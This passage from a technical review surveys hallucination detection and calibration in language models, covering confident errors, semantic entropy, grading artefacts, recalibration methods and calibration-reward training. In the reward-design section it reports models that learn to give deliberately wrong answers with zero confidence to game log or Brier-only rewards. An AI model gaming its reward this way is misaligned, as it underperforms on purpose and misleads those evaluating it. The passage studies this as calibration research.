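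The test shows that high certainty on these questions is repeatable. It is weaker evidence that confident errors are a distinct kind of error, because low certainty is repeatable too. For the same Mistral model, the similarity between the least certain hallucinations in the two settings was 22.6%, not far below the 28.2% for confident errors. Confident errors overlapped only 3 to 10 percentage points more than the least certain ones across the three base models, and 9 to 22 points more in the post-trained versions. Much of the overlap may therefore arise because some questions consistently get more confident answers than others.

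### Sorting errors by knowledge and certainty

Because the prompts were unusual, it was unclear whether the problem also occurs in ordinary use. A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used 56 everyday prompts, including requests for help modelled on real conversations and instructions to be factual. It also sorted errors by whether the model knows the right answer and by whether it is certain of its wrong answer.

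Under these prompts, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B gave wrong answers to between 4% and 11% of the questions they knew. Averaged over groups of prompts, 9% to 43% of these errors were above the best certainty threshold. So confident errors can occur without a misleading story or spelling mistakes in the prompt.

To check the knowledge axis, Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' hidden activations in a direction that separates right answers from hallucinations. The shift adds no facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had failed in all six attempts. The difference supports the classification, although most errors of both kinds remained.

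The new results also qualify the claim that post-training makes detection worse. The table shows how many of Mistral's errors on known questions were above the best threshold, which the researchers set separately for each version.

| Certainty measure | Questions | Base model | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | TriviaQA | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Token probability | Natural Questions | 39.6% | 28.7% |
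| Gap between top two tokens | TriviaQA | 18.1% | 21.8% |
| Gap between top two tokens | Natural Questions | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| Semantic entropy | Natural Questions | 20.0% | 31.2% |

With token probabilities, the post-trained version was slightly worse on one set and better on the other. The jump from 0.5 to 0.9 is therefore partly an error in magnitude, which a higher threshold can offset. With semantic entropy, the post-trained version was clearly worse on both sets. This fits the earlier calculation, where sharpening the probabilities preserved their order but made ten samples agree on almost every question.

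The percentages cover only errors on questions the model knows, which are a small part of all errors. Llama-3.1-8B knew the answers to 7,038 questions in Natural Questions and failed all six attempts on 14,739. A failure rate of about 11% on the known questions gives roughly 750 errors. If the model also fails most of the other questions, about 5% of its errors are on questions it knows. The study does not measure how often the model is certain when it lacks the answer.

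Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, cover more of these cases. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings. They call an error a semantic illusion if any version produces the right answer, and a confabulation if every version produces a wrong answer with no expression of doubt. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean almost the opposite, an error that changes from sample to sample, so "recoverable" is a clearer name for the first kind and "persistent" for the second.

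The researchers tested seven detectors based on uncertainty, some of which also read hidden activations. These are the results when one of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know":

| Type of error | Share of errors | Missed by the detectors, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent, with no doubt in any version | 4% | 50.4% |
| Recoverable | 64% | 35.9% |
| Never right, but with doubt in some version | 32% | 30.8% |

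When models could answer "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the persistent errors, though the rate varied widely between methods. Without that option, 36% of the errors were persistent, and the detectors missed 34.2% of them. Allowing "I don't know" thus moved most persistent errors into the doubtful group and left a few that were harder to catch. Because so few remained, they made up only about 6% of all the errors the detectors missed, while recoverable errors made up about two-thirds.

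Kim and colleagues also found that the detectors gave their highest hallucination scores, 0.57 on average, to questions on which the model expressed doubt in some version. The other two groups each averaged 0.42. A detector can therefore do well on a mixed test largely by flagging questions on which the model sometimes expresses doubt. Scores based on doubt in the wording of the reply were best at finding these questions and worst at finding persistent errors.

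### The same wrong answer in every sample

Semantic entropy cannot catch an error that a model repeats in every sampled answer. Li and colleagues measured how often this happens by drawing ten answers per question from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. For about 12% of the model's hallucinations, all ten answers were identical.

The researchers then used two methods to train models to vary their answers. In supervised training, the model learned several differently worded correct answers to each question. In DPO, it learned to prefer a list of varied correct answers over a repetitive list. The answers in each list have the same meaning, so the training does not directly teach the model to change the substance of its answers.

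Combining both methods raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.732 to 0.839 for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, but a comparison with ordinary training changes how that gain should be interpreted.

| Further training | AUROC | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 58.8% |
| Ordinary supervised training | 0.803 | 48.0% |
| Supervised training on varied answers | 0.805 | 51.8% |
| DPO for varied answers | 0.807 | 58.8% |
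| Supervised training and DPO for varied answers | 0.839 | 52.8% |

Ordinary supervised training produced two-thirds of the improvement without any deliberate variety. It also lowered accuracy, so the detector had a different set of errors to detect. The DPO result is the clearest evidence that variety helps, because detection improved by 0.075 while accuracy stayed the same. Results elsewhere were less consistent. For Mistral on SQuAD, supervised training on varied answers gave a lower AUROC (0.710) than ordinary supervised training (0.749).

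Supervised training on varied answers made more of the errors detectable. At a threshold that accepts 80% of correct answers, the share of hallucinations also accepted fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on the open version of Natural Questions and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD.

Training the models to vary their wording raised semantic entropy more for wrong answers than for right ones. If the models had preferred the wrong answers as strongly as the right ones, the meaning of both should have remained equally stable. Some of the repeated errors therefore reflected a weaker preference than ten identical answers suggest.

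An overly sharp distribution could hide such a preference. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to a false answer to one question and 0.9999 to a true answer to another. Ten samples will almost always agree on both. If each answer is one token with one alternative, doubling the temperature lowers the probabilities to 0.91 and 0.99. All ten samples then agree on the false answer 38% of the time and on the true one 90% of the time, so the difference becomes visible. But Li and colleagues found that their trained models did better than the originals with a higher temperature or other changes to the sampling, so uniformly sharpened probabilities are unlikely to be the full explanation.

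The study shows that repeated wrong answers are not a fixed property of what a model has learned, because training on 10,000 or fewer questions changed how often those answers escaped detection. It does not prove that post-training caused the repetition, since it did not compare the models with their base versions, and training can reduce a problem without reversing its original cause.

### Common misconceptions

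Greater variety helps less if the model learned the falsehood from its training text. On TruthfulQA, the question set about misconceptions, a model that accurately predicts what people write will give the wrong answer a high probability, and may confirm it when asked.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested output-based scores on this set. For the open model Qwen2-7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 and P(True) 0.64. Semantic entropy did not exceed 0.60 for any of the four models compared. In a separate comparison of question sets, also with Qwen2-7B, P(True) worked well on ordinary questions, scoring between 0.93 and 0.95 on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. It failed on TruthfulQA, whose questions were chosen because people get them wrong, scoring only 0.48.

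The semantic entropy result calls for some caution because Cho and colleagues supplied the models with right and wrong answers to each question instead of letting them write their own. In its usual form, semantic entropy gives both answers the same score, so its AUROC could stay near 0.5 even if it were useful for deciding which questions to check.

*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) found a similar weakness without using semantic entropy. It scored responses from three open models by the average log probability of their tokens. AUROC was 0.55 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 on TriviaQA. P(True) was also weak on TruthfulQA, at 0.53 to 0.60. The low scores on misconceptions are therefore not just a side effect of one detector or one way of supplying answers.

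### Misleading context

A model can also become confidently wrong because of text in its prompt, which matters for systems that search for documents and give them to the model before it answers. Zhou and colleagues tested three open models under three conditions: with no context, with an accurate passage, and with a false but plausible passage written by another model. They used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, and 1,000 from Natural Questions.

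Each model answered every question 15 times in each condition. The researchers selected the questions on which more than 60% of the answers were right without context and fewer than 40% were right with the false passage. On these questions, measured uncertainty stayed low or fell with the false passage, and its distribution became narrower for all three models. Uncertainty would be expected to rise if a model had detected a conflict between the passage and what it had learned in training.

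In one example, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Joe Biden" when asked for the US president without context. When given a passage claiming that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it answered "Oliver Trump", and its raw scores for the next token were higher than before.

The uncertainty measure uses the raw scores of the most likely tokens, before the model converts them into probabilities, and averages over the least uncertain tokens in each response. A fall in this measure therefore doesn't correspond to a specific rise in the probability of the whole answer. The result may also reflect the model's justified confidence about what the passage says. But a detector that treats this confidence as the chance that the answer is right will still accept the error, and it cannot tell a good passage from a bad one.

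Suppose a search system returns an accurate passage for 100 questions and a false one for another 100. The model follows the passage each time and always has a confidence of 0.95. If 95 of the answers are right in the first group and 5 in the second, confidence matches accuracy in the first group. But because every answer has the same confidence, the AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5, and no threshold can separate the two groups.

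### False alarms on right answers

A detector also fails when it flags a correct answer. Simhi and colleagues found many correct answers with low certainty, even on questions that the model had answered correctly six times. Lowering the certainty threshold would make the detector accept more of these answers, but also more hallucinations.

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. The base Mistral model gave 691 wrong and 18,916 right answers. A hypothetical detector that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 20% of the right answers would flag 553 errors and 3,783 right answers, or about seven false alarms for each error it catches. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same detector would raise only one false alarm for every four errors it catches. AUROC would not reveal this difference, because it does not depend on how common errors are.

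A model's answers can vary even when all of them are right. If a user asks for the name of a moon of Jupiter, the model may answer Europa in one sample, Io in another and Ganymede in a third. Semantic entropy puts these answers in separate groups and treats the spread as uncertainty. Li and colleagues give this as one reason semantic entropy works less well on the open version of Natural Questions, where many questions have more than one valid answer. Their training for variety does not address this problem and could make it worse by encouraging the model to move between valid answers.

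### How well output-based scores still work

The signal is still useful despite these failures. Xie and colleagues tested five open models on seven tasks, including trivia, school mathematics, news classification and common-sense questions. Each model's average AUROC was between 0.749 and 0.810. AUROC was at least 0.68 in all 35 combinations of model and task, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

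Average ECE was between 0.111 and 0.256 in the same tests. These models' confidence scores were therefore often far from their true accuracy, but right answers received higher scores than wrong ones about three-quarters of the time or more. This is evidence that token probabilities can track correctness even when they are badly calibrated.

The result depends on which token probabilities the detector uses. For multiple-choice and classification tasks, Xie and colleagues divided the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all allowed labels. For trivia and mathematics, they did not use the probability of the answer. They asked the model whether its answer was correct and computed

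confidence = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

This makes the score a form of P(True), so the trivia results say little about the probability of the answer's own wording.

Dividing an answer's raw probability by the total probability of the allowed options made a large difference for some models. Without this step, the probability of "Yes" or of a label also depends on how much probability the model puts on irrelevant tokens, such as a different spelling. For Gemma 3 4B, the division raised average AUROC from 0.538 to 0.748. For GLM-4 9B, it was about 0.79 either way. A model's confidence can therefore appear to fail because of how researchers extract the score.

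### Grading errors and answer length

Many researchers mark answers as right or wrong using ROUGE-L, which measures overlap by the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. They commonly count an answer as wrong if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is below 0.3.

The rule penalises long answers. Suppose the reference answer is "Ottawa" and the model writes a sentence of n words that contains it. The shared series is one word, so the share of the reference that the answer covers is 1, and the share of the answer that overlaps is 1/n. The standard combination of these two shares gives

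ROUGE-L = 2 / (n + 1)

A five-word sentence scores 0.33 and passes, while a six-word sentence scores 0.29 and counts as a hallucination. A detector that simply flags longer answers will then seem to detect hallucinations.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares this kind of grading with grading by a language model, which judges whether each answer means the same as the reference. The table shows the AUROC of two output-based scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with no worked examples in the prompt. An answer's perplexity is high when its tokens have low average probability.

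| Model and questions | Score | Graded by overlap | Graded by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Perplexity | 0.843 | 0.627 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.726 | 0.707 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 |
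| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Perplexity | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.769 | 0.832 |

The largest fall is from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31%. The paper reports 45.9% because it divides the loss by the lower score instead of the higher one. The inflation did not appear for Llama on TriviaQA, where both scores looked better under the language-model judge. Semantic entropy changed less than perplexity for Mistral and kept an AUROC above 0.70 in every case, so its usefulness does not depend on faulty grading.

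Three people marked 200 of Mistral's answers to compare the two graders. The language-model judge's agreement with them was 0.723 and ROUGE's was 0.142, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures probably exaggerate how often ROUGE fails on ordinary answers, because the researchers chose many answers on which the graders disagreed.

Answers marked wrong by the better grader also tend to be longer, so length is a useful but shallow signal of error. In tests with five worked examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.784 and 0.635 for perplexity. For Mistral, length did better than perplexity and nearly as well as semantic entropy. A new detector that does not clearly beat this baseline may be measuring little more than length.

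*The Illusion of Progress* directly tests how length affects the results by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which changes the length but not the facts. With ROUGE as the grader, measured AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

### Errors of size, errors of ranking and errors that are neither

Whether a new threshold would help depends on what kind of failure lets the error through.

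| Failure | Kind | Effect of a new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training raises token probabilities but mostly keeps their order | Size | Restores most of the detector's performance |
| The model gives the same false answer in every sample | Ranking | None, because right answers have the same score |
| The model repeats a common misconception | Ranking | Little, because true and false answers get similar scores |
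| The model follows accurate and false passages with equal confidence | Ranking | None, unless the detector also checks the passage |
| Right answers get low scores | Ranking | Fewer false alarms, but more missed errors |
| One in ten answers with a calibrated score of 90% is wrong | Neither | Catches these errors only by flagging the right answers too |
| The grader marks a right answer as wrong | Neither | None, because the mistake is in the test |

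Confident errors like those Simhi and colleagues found are not evidence of overconfidence until researchers also count the right answers with the same score. On TriviaQA, the base Mistral model gave a probability above 0.5 to about 20% of its 691 hallucinations in the Child setting, or about 140 answers. If even half of the 18,916 right answers were also above 0.5, about 99% of all the answers above that threshold would be right. That error rate is consistent with a calibrated score or even an underconfident one.

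## Repairs and what they restore

A repair can help a detector by correcting confidence levels or by improving how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Many repairs correct the levels without changing the ranking.

### Rescaling the scores

The simplest repairs leave the model alone and pass its scores through a fitted function. A developer marks a sample of answers as right or wrong and chooses the function that gives the lowest log loss on them. If s is the original score and x = ln(s / (1 − s)) is its log-odds, the two best-known functions are

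temperature scaling: new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/T))

Platt scaling: new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(wx + b)))

Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, T, and a value above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, has a slope w and a shift b. Temperature scaling is the special case without the shift (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). Some versions of Platt scaling, such as the one in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024), use the score itself instead of its log-odds. Temperature scaling became the standard repair for neural networks after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that it was the simplest method and often the most effective.

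The shift can matter a great deal. Fitting both functions to the earlier example with three groups of 100 answers gives these scores:

| Accuracy | Inflated score | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 60% | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

Temperature scaling with T at about 4.8 lowers ECE from 0.35 to 0.18. It cannot do much better because it never moves a score across 0.5, so answers that are right 30% of the time still score above 0.5. Platt scaling lowers ECE to 0.03. At the cost rule's threshold of 0.8, the detector flags no answers with the inflated scores, every answer with the temperature-scaled scores, and the two less accurate groups with the Platt-scaled scores, which gives the lowest total cost. AUROC is 0.78 in all three cases.

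Platt scaling preserves the ranking whenever w is positive. A negative w reverses it, which helps only if the original ranking was worse than guessing. In the history and medicine example, the best w is about −1.8, and AUROC rises from 0.26 to 0.74. The reversal works only because each subject had its own score.

Temperature scaling can also change how answers to different questions rank by confidence when a developer applies it to all the options of a multiple-choice question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes it as preserving the ranking, but this refers to the options within one question. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12 on one question, and 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01 on another. With T = 2, each probability becomes its square root, rescaled so that the four sum to 1. The top options then have probabilities of 0.43 and 0.49,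 so the second question now has the more confident answer. Whether this change helps depends on whether one strong rival option makes an error more likely than several weak ones do.

### Correcting overlapping groups of questions

Multicalibration improves on rescaling by using information about the question as well as the score. It requires scores to be calibrated within each of many possibly overlapping groups. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) applied it to hallucinations. The paper's motivating example is a model that is underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about citations for mathematical theorems. Its scores can be perfectly calibrated on average because the two errors cancel.

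The groups can come from clusters of similar prompts, or from a language model that answers yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics. The basic algorithm then works as follows:

1. Round every score to a grid of values.
2. For each combination of a group and a score, compute the gap between the share of right answers and the score.
3. Find the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by how many answers it contains.
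4. Add its gap to the scores of those answers, and round again.
5. Repeat until every group meets the target.

The target is for each group's average squared gap, multiplied by the group's share of all answers, to be below a tolerance α. The algorithm needs fewer than 4/α² rounds.

Consider 200 answers that all have a score of 0.70. Half the questions ask for a citation and half concern an obscure subject, so there are four combinations of 50 answers each. The model is right on 90% of the questions with neither feature, 70% of those with exactly one, and 50% of those with both. Overall accuracy is 70%, so ECE is 0, but AUROC is 0.5. If the groups are "all answers", "citation" and "obscure", the corrections can run like this:

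| Answers corrected | Neither | Citation only | Obscure only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Citation answers at 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| All answers at 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Obscure answers at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Obscure answers at 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| All answers at 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
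| All answers at 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Each score now equals the accuracy of the answers that received it, and AUROC has risen to 0.68. Because the groups overlap, some corrections partly undo earlier ones, so the algorithm has to repeat. The ranking improves only because the groups carry information about accuracy that the original score lacked.

The experiments of 2024 used P(True) scores from four language models of that period, including Mistral-7B. The basic algorithm overfitted, so Detommaso and colleagues also built a version that corrects larger sets of answers, rescales the scores in each set instead of shifting them by a constant, and stops when the error on separate validation data no longer falls. These are the average Brier scores:

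| Questions | Original | Simple rescaling | Basic multicalibration | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

Simple rescaling, a form of Platt scaling without groups, accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The improved algorithm lowers the Brier score by at most another 0.004, and the basic one does worse than simple rescaling on all six datasets. Results for individual MMLU subjects are similar. In law, the average squared calibration error fell from 0.126 to 0.010 with simple rescaling and to 0.009 with the improved algorithm. Multicalibration helped more in a few subjects, such as security, where the error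 was 0.038 with simple rescaling and 0.024 with groups.

Detommaso and colleagues' main results do not include AUROC, so they do not directly show how much the ranking improved. The MathQA result suggests that it sometimes did not improve. Detectors using either repaired score classified 77.8% of the answers correctly. If 22.2% of the answers were right, a detector that flagged every answer would have the same accuracy, and a constant score of 0.222 would have the same Brier score as both repaired scores, 0.173.

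Combining several scores gives a detector more information. Valentin and colleagues multicalibrated each score and then fitted a logistic regression to the results. On trivia questions, the best single score, from SelfCheckGPT, had a Brier score of 0.143 and classified 80.1% of answers correctly. The combination lowered the Brier score to 0.111 and raised accuracy to 85.9%. Since the separate scores were already calibrated, the gain probably comes from better separation of right and wrong answers. The gain was smaller on the other three datasets, where the Brier score improved by 0.002 to 0.009. Combining scores can also save money, because SelfCheckGPT and P(True) together did as well with three model calls as SelfCheckGPT alone did with nine.

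### Labelled answers and changing questions

All these repairs need answers that someone has marked as right or wrong, and more detailed corrections need more of them. If the true accuracy of a group of answers is 70%, an estimate from a sample of 25 will typically be off by about nine percentage points, and an estimate from 400 by about two. Valentin and colleagues used 80% of each dataset to fit the calibration, or about 14,000 labelled answers for trivia.

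The repaired scores also depend on future questions resembling the labelled ones. If users start asking for more citations, multicalibrated scores stay calibrated because they are calibrated within each group of questions, not only on average. But multicalibration offers no protection if the citations become harder or a new kind of question appears. Detommaso and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only prompts like those in the calibration data and excludes prompts designed to defeat it.

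When the questions change, rescaling all scores with one positive slope may leave them too high or too low, but it doesn't change their ranking. Correcting each group separately can make the ranking worse. For example, if a developer connects the model to a library catalogue and its citations become reliable, a correction fitted to the old citations will still put them at the bottom of the ranking.

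### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can teach a model to state honest confidence in the first place. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence c, and earns

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second subtracts the answer's Brier score. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

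If an answer is right with probability p, its average reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals the probability p that the answer is correct, whatever the model's accuracy. With p = 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 0.95 gives only 0.24. A model that states c = p receives p² on average, so choosing the answer most likely to be correct also increases its reward.

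Both the correctness reward and the Brier penalty are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model that is right 60% of the time loses an average of at least 0.24 points per question, while a model that deliberately answers wrongly and states zero confidence loses nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that the Brier score works in RLCR because it is bounded. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it is unbounded, and an honest model with p = 0.6 would earn an average of 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, less than the 0 it would earn for a deliberate error stated with zero confidence.

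On a toy task in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. Its ECE was 0.00 and its accuracy was 0%. The model trained with the Brier score had an ECE of 0.02 and an accuracy of 34.4%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same behaviour on realistic questions in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small post-trained model, on questions that require combining several sources, with two of the sources removed at random. The table shows its accuracy at three levels of question difficulty.

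| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the Brier penalty is doubled, an honest answer has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. Deliberate errors therefore score higher on hard questions, and the relative drop in accuracy was largest there. The RLCR reward barely reduced accuracy. Tan and colleagues also left out the division by the standard deviation that made GRPO's forecasts overconfident in the gene experiment.

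### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR did cost accuracy, and attributed this to the supposed conflict between accuracy and calibration discussed earlier. Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), has the model write its reasoning and answer first and its confidence last. The tokens of the reasoning and answer receive a reward only for correctness, and the tokens of the confidence receive

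confidence reward = −|c − (λ × group accuracy + (1 − λ) × z)|

Group accuracy is the share of correct answers among the model's eight sampled responses to the question, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Group accuracy is a steadier measure of the question's difficulty than a single right or wrong answer, while z lets the model learn to tell its good responses from its bad ones.

The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B over five mathematics tests, using stated confidence.

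| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.753 |

DCPO had an ECE of 0.128 and an accuracy of 60.8%, about the same as the GRPO model's 60.4% when it wasn't asked for a confidence score. The often-cited fall in ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 compares DCPO with the model before any of this training, and ordinary GRPO accounts for 0.063 of that fall. DCPO's confidence scores were also better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. On MATH-500, the largest of the tests whose results Ma and colleagues break down by method, AUROC was 0.475 after GRPO, 0.782 after RLCR and 0.861 after DCPO.

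When Ma and colleagues applied a combined reward to the whole response instead of using separate rewards, ECE rose to 0.258 and accuracy fell to 57.3%. This supports using separate rewards in their setting, whether or not the theory behind them is right.

Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that a model is right on 60% of its responses but cannot tell which ones. The targets are 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones. Stating the accurate confidence of 0.6 loses 0.24 points on average, while stating 0.8 loses only 0.20, so the reward favours overconfidence. With λ = 1, every response has the same target and stating 0.6 is best, but the reward does not encourage higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

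### Training for ranking

Wang and colleagues designed calibration-aware policy optimisation (CAPO) to improve the ranking directly. Its score is the average log probability of a response's tokens. For each pair of a right and a wrong response to the same question, let d be the right response's score minus the wrong one's. CAPO minimises

ln(1 + e^(−d/τ))

where τ controls how sharply the loss falls as d grows. Each pair influences training in proportion to 1 / (1 + e^(d/τ)). With τ = 0.5, the weight is 0.73 if the wrong response leads by 0.5, 0.27 if the right one leads by 0.5, and 0.02 if it leads by 2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs in the wrong order. GRPO gives all such pairs equal weight, so it can keep widening gaps that are already wide, which does nothing for AUROC.

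CAPO also drops correct responses to which the base model assigns a very low probability, since they may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses to which it assigns a very high probability, since they may contain only a small error. Without this filter, accuracy stopped improving early and sometimes fell.

On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, AUROC was 0.79 after CAPO and 0.54 after GRPO for a model with seven billion parameters, and 0.78 and 0.63 for one with 1.5 billion. CAPO's accuracy was similar or better. These AUROCs compare responses to the same question, whereas a detector usually has to compare answers to different questions. A more relevant test let the models abstain when their confidence was below a threshold. At the same number of abstentions, more of the remaining answers were right after CAPO than after GRPO. All the tests were in mathematics. For factual questions, the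 closest equivalent is the training for varied answers described earlier, which raised the AUROC of semantic entropy.

When every response to a question is wrong, CAPO cannot learn from it because there is no right response to form a pair, but RLCR still can. If all eight responses are wrong, RLCR gives each a reward of −c², where c is the stated confidence, so responses with lower confidence still get higher rewards. RLCR is therefore better suited in principle to errors that a model repeats in every sample, but only if the model sometimes states low confidence.

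### Stated confidence that starts out bunched

Models seldom state low confidence at the start of training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Most used one of a few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong.

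Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces. As in the earlier simple model with one adjustable score per response, a confidence value that the model rarely states gets only a small update. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and states its confidence as either 0.95 or the calibrated 0.40. If it states 0.40 in one response out of a thousand, the update towards 0.40 is about 90 times smaller than if it stated 0.40 in one out of ten.

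Training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) lowered its expected calibration error, but the number of different confidence values per question stayed low. The model mostly moved probability between a few values it used often. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

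Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence in each response with

target = 0.5 × share of right responses + 0.5 × z

If 40% of the responses to a question are right, the confidence targets are 0.7 for right responses and 0.2 for wrong ones, which average 0.4 across all the responses. Before balancing, 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model's responses to many questions were all right or all wrong. The researchers therefore selected an equal number of responses for each target. The model learns confidence from all the selected responses but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

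The tests covered eight sets of mathematics problems like those in the training data and eight sets of other questions, most of them factual.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Correctness reward only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.782 | 0.324 | 0.681 |
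| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.104 | 0.851 | 0.173 | 0.728 |

In the test results, RLCR raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.719 to 0.824, although Wang, Luo and colleagues write that AUROC failed to rise during training. Bunched confidence therefore limits the improvement in ranking but does not prevent it. The results also cast doubt on DCPO's advantage, because RLCR had the higher AUROC on both kinds of question and slightly higher accuracy on mathematics (65.3%, compared with 64.7% for DCPO and 64.2% for training on correctness alone).

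A repair can improve the size of confidence scores while making them worse at ranking answers. On the other questions, CalibSFT alone cut ECE from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. Even the best combinations transferred only partly. After mathematics training, their ECE on the other questions was still at least 0.17, and their AUROC was 0.71 to 0.73. Most of those questions were factual, so they are closer than mathematics questions to what a hallucination detector has to handle.

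### Reading the model's hidden activations

If a false answer and a true one look alike in the model's output, a detector can look inside the model instead. An internal-state detector records the activations at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the question or the answer, as a list of numbers h. In its simplest form, called a linear probe, it computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

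where w·h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The formula resembles Platt scaling, but it has thousands of inputs in place of one. A probe can therefore rank answers in a completely new order. It can also learn features of the labelled examples that have nothing to do with truth.

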